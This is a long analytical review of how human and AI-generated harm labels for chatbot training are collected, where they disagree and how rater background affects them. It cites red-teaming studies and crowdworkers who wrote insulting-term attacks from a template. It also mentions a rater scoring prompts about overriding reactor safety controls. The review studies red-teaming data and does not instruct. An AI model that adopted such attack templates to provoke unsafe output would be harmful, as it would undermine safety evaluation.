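Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those about hate and toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, these subjects made up 0.05 and 0.14 per cent of requests. The formula therefore gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 requests, and about seven for hate and toxicity. The published results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula, apparently because the calculation swapped their shares of real requests. The formula improves on a refusal rate alone, but it estimates exposure rather than injury, and one reply that encourages a suicide could easily do more damage than seven hateful jokes.

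Databases of AI incidents instead start with something that has already gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, collects any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, according to its editors' guide, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) defends such collections as reasonable evidence of real harm and notes that aviation and cybersecurity have used incident records to reduce risk. It also lists reporting bias among their limitations.

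The bias in incident databases is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test harm labels, because the databases probably overrepresent offensive replies for some of the same reasons that raters might. A journalist will report a chatbot that praises Hitler, because a screenshot is enough for a story. The employer who receives a polite accusation probably won't know that a chatbot wrote it, and the flatmate it accuses may never see it. Incidents are also hard to count. *A pragmatic classification framework* explains that one automated database can list a single event several times when newspapers return to it later, although so much harm goes unreported that even an inflated count is probably a lower bound for most types of harm.

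*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest attempt to connect incidents with harm detection. The team, from the company Giskard AI, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved and enough of the text was public. They wrote a corrected version of each and ran all 136 conversations through ten moderation systems, programs that try to detect unsafe content. They concluded that these systems left a significant gap in protection.

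This test is useful because the conversations come from real failures rather than ones a red-teamer imagined. But Le Jeune and colleagues chose incidents that could harm the company running the chatbot, and damage to its reputation was the main harm in almost 90 per cent of them. A chatbot that swears at a customer can deeply embarrass the company even if the customer finds it funny. Legal liability accounted for just over a tenth, including claims of defamation, which is the kind of injury in the flatmate example. The study also tested software, so it can't show whether the human raters behind any dataset would have recognised the failures.

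*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) offers stronger evidence about people outside the conversation. It examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and finds that harm to one child was often linked to wider harm that reached children who had never used the system. The most common types were psychological, or concerned children's dignity and how AI systems represented them. Such harms can be real injuries even when they sound like mere offence. For example, when classmates pass around a degrading fake picture of a child, they damage that child's reputation and safety at school.

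The incidents in the study of children involved misuse and failures of deployment or governance more often than defects in the model. *RealHarm* attributed 76 per cent of its incidents to flaws in the model, but it included only conversations in which the chatbot had said something wrong. The study of children covers a wider range of failures and is probably the better guide to how absent people get hurt. It also suggests a limit on what any rater could do, since someone who reads a request and a reply can't tell whether the user lied about having a person's consent. The study recommends that companies verify consent before a system depicts anyone.

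None of these studies tracks labelled replies to see whom they hurt. They show that absent people are sometimes injured and that automated filters miss some failures, but they don't show whether replies that raters call more harmful are more likely to injure someone.

In an experiment, researchers could show managers false accusations against a fictional employee and ask what they would do, since it would be unethical to send such accusations to real employers and wait for people to lose their jobs. For technical advice, they could randomly assign volunteers to attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous task with or without an assistant, and measure how many succeed. Raters would label the same messages and advice without seeing the results. If managers said they would act on the courteous accusations while raters marked the rude refusals as worse, the labels would be tracking offence, and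 researchers would know roughly how much injury the labels had missed.

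## How much of a label is discomfort, haste or guesswork?

A rater may mark the insulting refusal as more harmful than the polite accusation after weighing the two and deciding that the insult does more damage. The rater may also choose it because the insult made them uncomfortable, because they were in a hurry, or because they don't know how employers treat accusations of theft. Or they may have had no opinion until the question came up, and formed one from whatever stood out on the screen.

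| Source of the label | Effect on the flatmate pair | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unease | The rater marks the insult because "coward" is unpleasant to read | Ask separately how offensive and how damaging each reply is |
| Low effort | The rater skims both replies and clicks on either | Time the answers and include pairs with an obvious answer |
| Ignorance | The rater assumes that no employer would act on the message | Ask someone who knows about employment |
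| Opinion formed on the spot | The rater marks the insult today but might mark the accusation next week | Show the same pair again later |

### What the agreement figures can show

Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on about 63 per cent of roughly 320 comparisons, a rate they called poor. Chance alone would produce agreement on half the pairs, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly 0.26. The test data mixed helpfulness and harm, so these figures don't measure agreement on harm alone. With so few comparisons, the agreement rate could also be off by about five points either way. Bai and colleagues suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, since their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

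Different situations could produce 63 per cent agreement between the researchers and crowdworkers. Perhaps everyone saw the same answer in 26 per cent of the pairs and guessed in the rest. Or perhaps nobody guessed, and the two groups held firm but opposite views on 37 per cent of the pairs. More training might help if people were guessing, but if they held opposite views, it would only replace the crowdworkers' views with the company's.

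The largest preference model had learned only from crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers themselves did. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement was noise, since a model trained on many people's choices averages out some of their individual slips, which would explain the result. Both the difference and the sample were small, though.

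A later study, Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), found even less agreement. It asked 50 people on Prolific to pick the better of two replies, and their choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's public data only 56.1 per cent of the time. These were different people from Anthropic's raters and probably saw different pairs, so the seven-point gap between the two studies may not mean much, but both figures are closer to the 50 per cent expected by chance than to full agreement.

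Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on whether a red-team attack had made the assistant "say something bad". They sampled 500 attacks on an assistant that had only been prompted to behave well and 500 on one trained with human feedback.

| Raters | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | Five points, from 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure (0 to 2) | 0.49 |
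| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

The Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 overstates how divided the raters were. It treats the points on a scale as unrelated categories, so a 3 against a 4 counts as much as a 0 against a 4. Reducing the scale to two values removes many of these minor disagreements and raises kappa to 0.55. That is far better than chance but still leaves plenty of doubt about individual attacks. These values don't measure whether the raters were right about harm, because the raters were judging how well an attack had worked.

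### Paying by the task

Anthropic's rates for Mechanical Turk workers come to between $1.50 and $1.90 a conversation. At the researchers' minimum estimate of ten conversations an hour, a worker had about six minutes per conversation to write the messages and choose between two replies at every turn. Someone who finished in three minutes would earn twice as much per hour.

Ganguli and colleagues saw that some workers built attacks from a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". With ten groups of people for X and the 26 letters for Y, a worker could produce 260 attacks, worth $390 to $494, from one idea. The instructions asked for creativity and discouraged obvious profanity, but the pay rewarded speed. The researchers understood this and described the attacks as low-quality, though they did not say how many there were.

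Attacks copied from a template skew the data towards offensive language, even if workers choose carefully between the replies. The workers usually choose between two insults, or between an insult and a refusal, so a preference model trained on their choices learns about rude words and almost nothing about believable lies.

Low effort also affects fact-checking. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much checking. The workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Clicking a link takes seconds and no expertise, so this looks more like haste than ignorance. These were judgments of helpfulness, but a rater who doesn't click a link probably won't look up a dose of medicine when judging harm either.

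Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons before training preference models on them, to test how much damage bad labels do. Reversing 16.3 per cent of the labels halved a small model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. The same drop in a model 23 times larger required reversing 32.6 per cent. A random guess picks the wrong label half the time, so about a third of raters' choices would have to be random guesses to reverse 16 per cent of the labels.

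Accuracy at picking the preferred reply, the usual test of a preference model, barely showed the damage. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. When half the labels were reversed, the data held no information about preferences, but the model still tended to give longer replies higher scores.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest scores erased nearly all the models had learned, while reversing the 30 per cent with the widest gaps left most of it intact. This is concerning because raters probably guess most often on close pairs. But guessing would reverse only about half of those labels, and Wu reversed all of them, so ordinary guesswork should do less damage.

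### Did the work upset the raters?

Ganguli and colleagues report that red-teamers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, but the published figures come from the Upwork reviewers, who read other people's attacks. The survey asked reviewers how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
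| Attentive | 1.73 |
| Active | 1.33 |
| Alert | 1.02 |
| Determined | 0.98 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Upset | 0.31 |
| Ashamed, nervous or afraid | 0.24 each |
| Hostile | 0.16 |

These numbers are reassuring, and some reviewers added that the tasks were fun, but they come from only 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. An average of 0.31 could mean that "upset" was rated 1 in fifteen responses, or 3 in five, and 0 in all the others. The researchers sent the survey through the Slack channel they used for instructions and support. They removed names from the responses, but people who hoped for more work may still have wanted to sound cheerful.

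The reviewers also had unusually good working conditions. They were paid by the hour, had daily contact with the research staff, and could preview a conversation and skip it. The workers in Nairobi who labelled text for OpenAI described lasting distress, so the survey doesn't represent safety labelling in general.

Raters who report little distress may still base some labels on unease. A rater can find the word "coward" nasty enough to click on and feel fine afterwards. The survey asked about whole batches of work, so it can't show whether a rater's feelings about a particular reply affected its rating. The researchers originally planned to repeat the survey after every 100 conversations to track changes over time, but the responses came in too irregularly to be much use for studying fatigue.

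*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about exposure. In the study, 100 Americans on Prolific rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Raters who reported more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to give higher ratings, as did heavier users of social media. Bad experiences may have made them more sensitive to unpleasant subjects, or taught them what such behaviour does to its targets. Because the study compared different people at one time, it can't show whether someone who labels abusive text for months becomes stricter or grows numb. Researchers could test that by including the same replies in a rater's first and tenth weeks of work.

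These raters were asked a better question than most, because they were told to imagine that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer, which directed their attention to what the answer would do. They gave higher ratings to prompts about harm to children, self-harm and crime, and lower ratings to prompts linked to psychological or social harm once other features were taken into account. So they seem to have responded to immediate danger. Unease could still have contributed, because harm to children is also unpleasant to think about. They would probably give lower ratings to harm like the flatmate's, which is a lost job and a ruined reputation.

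### Opinions formed on the spot

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. The political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions twice, months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He called such answers non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that training data for chatbots has the same problem, and that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

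They sort labels into four types, according to how much each reveals about the rater's values.

| Type | Meaning | Information about values | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but answers anyway | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds a view from whatever stands out | Weak | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
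| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | None | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps still unsettled | Strong | Train on it and keep real differences of opinion |

To tell them apart, the researchers propose four tests of consistency. A rater should give similar answers when the same item returns later, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and when two replies swap places. The rater's answers to different questions about the same value should also fit together. The researchers acknowledge that these tests can't detect raters who understand "harmful" differently but apply their own meaning consistently. The tests would also miss steady unease, because someone who always marks the ruder reply would pass all four.

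The researchers first looked at PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies, and found 44 cases where one person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

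This is weak evidence about harm labels. All 25 non-attitudes came from greetings, other pleasantries and factual questions, and none came from the four cases that involved moral or political values. The method also partly determined this result, because the researchers called something a non-attitude when they could see no plausible reason for a preference. They examined only inconsistent scores, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

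PluriHarms is more relevant because its raters were judging harm. No rater saw a prompt twice, so the researchers looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs, three of which they considered equivalent. A rater's two scores for an equivalent pair differed by 15 points or less in 70.8 per cent of cases, but by more than 30 in 16.7 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

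That rater's judgment is hard to defend, but how often such large gaps occurred depended on the subject. Gaps exceeded 30 points in 24.2 per cent of cases for the reactor prompts and 22.2 per cent for two prompts about finding flaws in software, but in only 5 per cent for two simple questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. People who don't know how boron affects a reactor may not have realised that the two requests were alike. If so, the cause was ignorance, and asking an engineer would help more than rewording the question. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent, and another reader might reasonably think that ignoring alarms sounds worse.

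In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be clearly more harmful. Raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9 per cent of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these reversals as likely non-attitudes but accept that some could reflect unusual values.

Wu found that raters can give unreliable explanations when asked why they chose a reply. After each choice, his participants saw the reply they had picked and explained what made it better, but four times per person he secretly swapped in the reply they had rejected. Participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the other reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

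The page showed only one reply, so participants had to remember text they had just read, and some may have noticed the swap but said nothing. Because the swap came after they chose, the experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, not that their original choices were careless. If a rater later says they marked the insult because of its effect on a vulnerable user, that effect may not have been the reason. Wu suggests having raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose.

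### Should developers filter out inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but their detailed results support a smaller effect.

The 13.19 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. For the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 labels flipped when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped with only the inconsistent half. The headline figure of 18.7 per cent appears to add the two, for a total of 28. Removing the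 inconsistent raters flipped only 17 labels, or about 11 per cent. Some of these would probably flip even if the researchers removed half the raters at random, because scores near 50 can easily fall on either side.

An 11 per cent change would still matter to a developer, but it isn't clear that the filter removed the worse raters. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme and calculated for each rater:

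inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance for random prompts scored by the same rater.

They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable views and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or missing ones. Most raters averaged below 1. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in seriousness, and Li and colleagues wrote theirs to range from benign to clearly harmful. For example, a dataset might cover theft and school records, with five prompts on each, ranging from innocent to serious. One rater scores by seriousness and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within each theme. Another reacts to the topic and gives 90 to every prompt about theft and 20 to every prompt about school records. The first rater's ratio is close to 1, and the second's is zero. The filter would therefore keep the second rater and remove the first, even though the first paid more attention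 to the details of each prompt.

This may also help explain why the consistent raters were stricter. The researchers found a strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating, and concluded that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness. But the same correlation could appear if permissive raters were drawing finer distinctions. Someone who saves high scores for the worst requests will have a lower average, and more variation within risky themes, than someone who gives 90 to anything that sounds risky.

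Critics could also reply that raters are inconsistent because the cases are hard. PluriHarms has many hard cases, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64 per cent of the prompts from the three middle levels of an eleven-level scale of harm. The pace may have made these harder to judge. Half the raters finished within 65 minutes, including 60 other questions and a break, so they averaged less than 26 seconds per prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items. This is a fair answer to the charge of carelessness, but critics who blame hard cases would also expect careful raters to be consistent on the clear items and not on the rest.

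The danger of losing a minority view is more serious. Li and colleagues analysed the same ratings and concluded that much of the disagreement was systematic, with raters' backgrounds affecting how they judged particular harms. Ghafouri and colleagues found that background hardly predicted inconsistency, so their filter may not remove any one demographic group. But the people it excludes are more permissive on average, so it does remove an opinion. A developer who used it would get a stricter model and might wrongly credit the change to cleaner data. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a preference model.

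Repeating the same comparison is a better test, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it as a cheap first step. Each rater would see 5 to 8 per cent of their items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A rater who gives the same unusual answer twice probably means it, and a developer should keep that label even if most people disagree. If many raters change their answers on the same pair, it is probably difficult, and removing the raters won't make it easier. But someone who marks the insulting refusal both times may still be reacting to the word "coward", and the developer would have to ask a separate question about what happens to the flatmate to find out.

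## How much do harm labels depend on who the rater is?

Two careful, consistent raters can still label the same reply differently. If their labels depend on their age, sex, ethnicity or education, a company can change its harm labels by changing the mix of people it hires as raters. Several teams have tested whether labels depend on these traits by giving the same material to people from different groups and comparing their answers.

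### Early studies of toxic posts

The question first arose in work on software that detects abusive social media posts. Sap and colleagues (2022) collected ratings from 641 people on 15 posts, and from 173 people on about 600 others. According to the summary in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), raters' backgrounds correlated more strongly with how often they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive than with how they rated vulgar posts or posts in African American English.

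Goyal and colleagues (2022) compared toxicity ratings by African American raters and LGBTQ raters with ratings by people in neither group. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the differences were statistically significant and could affect a language model's performance. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but in a large study it can still be too small to matter.

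Raters' experience can matter as well as their identity. In a study of more than 17,000 raters (Kumar et al., 2021, also described by Homan et al.), LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call a post toxic, but people who often saw abuse aimed at others were less likely to. These studies asked about toxicity or offence, not whether a chatbot's reply would injure someone.

### Many raters for each conversation

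Aroyo and colleagues studied this question using chatbot conversations in their DICES dataset. The part they describe most fully contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each of 123 raters in the United States read every conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply. Most labelling tasks use three to five raters per conversation, which is far too few to compare groups of raters.

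The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four ethnic categories. They later removed 19 people who had rushed or had given every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half (49) belonged to Gen Z, the youngest generation, so the final pool was fairly balanced by ethnicity but not by age.

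Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation. Some covered whether the reply could directly lead to serious and immediate harm to people or animals, including people outside the conversation. Others covered unfair bias, misinformation, taking political sides, or promoting brands and celebrities. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall label for the conversation was "unsafe". A conversation in which the chatbot recommended a brand of trainers could therefore get the same overall label as one in which it helped someone poison another person. The dataset keeps the separate answers, so researchers can study harm by itself, but Aroyo and colleagues mostly report the overall label.

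In-house trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled all 350 conversations. One expert chose each label and a pool of five checked it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30 per cent of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4 per cent.

Ordinary people may have missed dangers that the experts noticed, but majority voting could also produce much of this gap. Individual raters judged conversations unsafe about a third of the time, and when 45 of 104 people find a conversation unsafe, the majority label is still safe. The experts may also have been applying company policy while the crowd relied more on personal judgment. The experts recorded a reason for each label, so a researcher could check how often they were thinking of someone absent from the conversation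 and how often of a rule about endorsements.

The ethnic group whose raters agree most with each other depends on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, which normally corrects for chance agreement. White raters agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues measured only the fraction of a group that gave its most popular answer. A group that nearly always says "safe" will score high on this uncorrected measure, which may explain the difference.

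### Where ethnicity, sex and age combine

Homan and colleagues, some of whom also made DICES, analysed these ratings together with those that people in India and the United States gave to 990 other conversations. The combined data had more than 101,000 overall labels from 252 raters.

Groups of raters can differ widely, as one example from Homan and colleagues shows. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy per cent of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of White raters. Raters have to connect the reply with the murder of Black Americans to see what is wrong, because it contains no rude words or dangerous instructions. Homan and colleagues suggest that this history made Black raters more sensitive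 to it.

They chose this conversation as an illustration, so its gap is probably wider than usual. Comparing the groups' averages over all the conversations would also be risky, because one strict person contributes hundreds of strict ratings. Homan and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, which in simplified form estimates

tendency to say unsafe = baseline + rater's own strictness + conversation's own seriousness + effects of the rater's groups.

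The terms for individual raters and conversations help keep one unusual rater or one shocking conversation from being mistaken for a group difference. The model can also include interactions, where the effect of one characteristic depends on another. For example, women might be stricter than men in one ethnic group and more lenient in another.

Homan and colleagues found that ethnicity had no clear effect by itself, except in a mixed category of seven people. Sex probably had some effect, but the estimated chance of a large effect was only 38 per cent. However, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give a rating other than safe, while East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to give an unsafe rating, and an average for all Asian women would hide both results.

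Some of the more striking results need caution:

| Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|
| Indigenous raters' chance of saying unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by 11 points | Only ten raters were Indigenous |
| Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to say unsafe | The plausible range runs from 0.79 to 15.71 times |
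| South Asian raters' chance of saying unsafe rose from 11% in the first round of labelling to 63% in the last, while White raters' chance rose from 7% to 13% | The last round used only raters in the United States, so the people changed as well as the conversations |
| Ratings changed with age | Homan and colleagues say in one place that older raters were stricter and in another that younger raters were |

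In their models, the measured factors account for 27 to 30 per cent of the variation in labels. That share includes more than the effect of demographics, because the models also included either the round of labelling or the experts' rating of severity, both of which reflect how bad the conversations were. Adding interactions to the model of the full dataset raised the figure only from 28.1 to 29.7 per cent, and the researchers acknowledge that the models with interactions predicted labels about as well as those without.

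### Comparing the prompt with the rater

Li and colleagues separated the two influences more clearly in PluriHarms by having 100 raters all judge the same 150 prompts. They started with 5,692 prompts and had a language model write eleven versions of each. Other models tagged each version with the kinds of harm and human values involved, and the researchers chose the final 150 to cover many subjects.

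The raters described their backgrounds and answered questionnaires about their moral views, values, empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. Li and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the 15,000 ratings each kind of information could explain.

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Rater's traits | 2.3% |
| Rater's traits and their interactions with each other | 6.9% |
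| Prompt features, traits and interactions between them | About 30% |

Prompts that touched on immediate dangers, such as harm to children, or on basic rights and fairness got higher ratings. Prompts about psychological and social harm or cultural inclusion got lower ratings. This pattern depends on how the language models tagged the prompts, and a lower rating doesn't mean raters thought psychological harm was harmless.

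Raters with more education gave lower harm ratings, as did men compared with women and liberals compared with conservatives. People who had experienced toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings, which seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding about people who often saw others abused. Being a target may affect people differently from being a bystander.

Ethnicity did not predict ratings by itself, but Li and colleagues compared White raters, who were the majority, with all other raters as a single group. If Black raters were stricter than White raters and Asian raters more lenient, these differences could cancel out. Ethnicity did interact with content in some cases. White, straight and more liberal raters each gave slightly more weight to harm to children, but even the largest of these interactions was only about 0.04 of a standard deviation in the ratings.

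### Why traits explain so little

Li and colleagues point out that the 2.3 per cent partly results from their study's design. A rater's age is the same for all 150 prompts, so it can help explain why one person's average is higher than another's, but not why the same person gives 5 to one prompt and 95 to the next. Because the prompts ranged from innocent to appalling, they accounted for most of the variation in ratings.

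Suppose half the raters score everything 10 points higher than the other half, which is a noticeable gap. Each half is then 5 points from the overall average, so the gap contributes 5², or 25, to the variance. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 30, their variance is 900 and the gap explains 2.8 per cent of it. If the researchers used only borderline prompts and the standard deviation fell to 15, the same gap would explain 11 per cent, even though the raters would differ from each other just as much.

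Shares of variance also exaggerate the contrast between prompts and people, because variance is based on squared distances. The prompt features explain about twelve times as much variance as the traits do, but their typical effect in rating points is only about 3.4 times as large.

On the other hand, the 6.9 per cent for traits and their interactions may be too high. That model used 24 predictors to describe 100 people, and even 24 random predictors would be expected to account for about a quarter (24/99) of the differences between their average ratings. Li and colleagues used a statistical penalty to limit this problem. However, their trait models, as described, allowed for similarities among ratings of the same prompt but not among ratings by the same person, which makes weak effects look more certain than they are.

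Traits and prompt features together left about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained, so even the higher figure doesn't show that harm labels merely mirror demographics. The unexplained part includes noise, details of the prompts that the tags missed, and personal differences that the questionnaires didn't capture. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a set of 100 scores from one rater, its predictions of that rater's other scores were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when they gave it the group's average scores instead. Raters therefore have habits of judgment that carry over from one prompt to another, but their age or politics reveals only a little about those habits.

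### Other countries and images

PluriHarms and the 350 DICES conversations used only raters in the United States, but *D3CODE* (2024) collected judgments of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions. It attributes disagreement to people's moral values as well as to the norms of their societies. Its participants judged offensiveness, so the dataset can't show whether people in different countries disagree as much about danger.

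In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to judge AI-generated images. The raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. Each person judged about 50 of 1,000 images, along with the prompts that produced them. The researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had been evenly split, which made differences between groups more likely to appear.

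The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen member of the first group would give a higher harm rating than a member of the second. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

| Groups compared | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Gen Z and Gen X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

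All these differences were statistically significant, but the one between Gen Z and Gen X was too small to matter in practice. The gaps narrowed when people guessed what others would think, perhaps because the groups had similar ideas of public opinion. If so, a company could reduce the influence of its raters' backgrounds by rewording the question, though it would then be collecting guesses about other people's opinions.

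Rastogi and colleagues call the answers to the two questions "harm to self" and "harm to others". These names can mislead readers interested in absent parties, because the second question asks about other people's opinions, not injuries to them. A believable fake photograph of the flatmate stealing could get low ratings on both questions and still get the flatmate fired.

The researchers also compared agreement within each group to the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women as a whole, 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for Black raters in Gen Z, so a narrower group can have a more distinct point of view. But agreement across the whole dataset was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If young Black raters agreed with outsiders at about that level, their agreement with each other would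 be only about 0.33, and they would still disagree about many images.

### Predicting one person's label

A difference between two groups may be of little use in predicting one member's answer. In the lynching conversation, about 16 of 23 Black raters and 9 of 25 White raters said unsafe. Guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be right for 32 of the 48, or 67 per cent. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right for 25, or 52 per cent. Knowing a rater's ethnicity clearly helps here, but the guesses are still wrong for a third of the raters, even though this gap was unusually wide.

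Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this kind of prediction on DICES and four other datasets, which covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. Together, the five datasets held 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the label a particular person had given a text. Some versions were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both.

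When the model had been given other labels by the same raters, their demographic details improved its predictions somewhat. Each rater's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For raters whose labels the model had never been given, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters whose combination was common. Demographic details helped the model mainly with the unique raters and gave no consistent help with the others. If a dataset contains only one Black man aged 60 to 69 with a college degree, that description identifies him, and the model can learn his personal rating habits from it.

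This is strong evidence against guessing a person's harm labels from a demographic profile, but weaker evidence that groups don't differ. The model was trained on only 86 of the DICES raters and tested on 25 others, so it had few people in any one group to learn from. Judging by these numbers, the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues rejected as unreliable also seem to have stayed in the data, which would make any real pattern harder to find. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) got a conflicting result, in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

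### When the rater's identity changes the label

According to Orlikowski and colleagues, earlier research found that a rater's identity had the strongest effect when the material concerned the rater's own group, such as LGBTQ people judging homophobic posts. The lynching conversation fits this pattern. How evenly raters are divided also matters, because companies often reduce several ratings to one majority label.

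The next table shows how this works for panels of five raters. The poison recipe and the crude joke are invented examples, and group A is five percentage points more likely than group B to call either one unsafe. The last row uses Homan and colleagues' figures for Black raters (A) and White raters (B).

| Reply | Group A says unsafe | Group B says unsafe | Chance that five raters from A label it unsafe | Chance that five raters from B do |
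|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison recipe | 95% | 90% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Crude joke | 53% | 48% | 56% | 46% |
| Lynching conversation | 70% | 36% | 84% | 25% |

The five-point gap hardly affects the label on the poison recipe, but it changes the label on the joke about one time in ten. The label on the lynching conversation depends heavily on who is on the panel. A company labeling poison recipes therefore gains little reliability from balancing its raters by ethnicity, but one labeling racial content could get the opposite label from a different panel.

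Harmlessness comparisons should be less sensitive than ratings to group differences in strictness, since these don't affect which of two replies a rater marks. Groups could still weigh an insult against a danger differently. The closest measure of this is the interactions between rater traits and content in PluriHarms, which were small. But DICES, PluriHarms and Rastogi and colleagues' image study collected ratings, so they can't show directly how much identity affects comparisons.

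If a pair of replies did divide people as sharply as the lynching conversation, a preference model trained on Black raters' choices would score one reply about 0.85 higher than the other, while a model trained on White raters' choices would score the same reply about 0.58 lower. Training with the two models would push the assistant in opposite directions.

A rater's job may matter at least as much as their background. Replacing the DICES crowd with a company expert would change about a third of the labels, nearly always from safe to unsafe. Ethnicity alone had no clear effect in Homan and colleagues' analysis, which included the same conversations. The two measures aren't exactly comparable, but a company that balanced its crowd by ethnicity and then let its own experts overrule the crowd could lose much of the benefit of balancing it.

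Balancing the raters also can't correct a tendency that most people share. If most raters of every age and ethnicity underestimate how much a false accusation would harm the flatmate, a balanced panel will too.

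## Whose judgments does an AI feedback model reproduce?

A company can avoid choosing a panel of raters by having a language model label the data. The model has no age, sex or ethnicity, but it was trained to judge using text that people wrote, and it applies a standard that people wrote. If those people underestimate how much a false accusation harms a flatmate, the model may repeat their mistake across hundreds of thousands of labels.

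### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without human harm labels. Many of them had worked on Anthropic's earlier assistants, which learned from crowdworkers' labels and often gave evasive replies. The researchers replaced the harm labels with short written principles, which they called a constitution.

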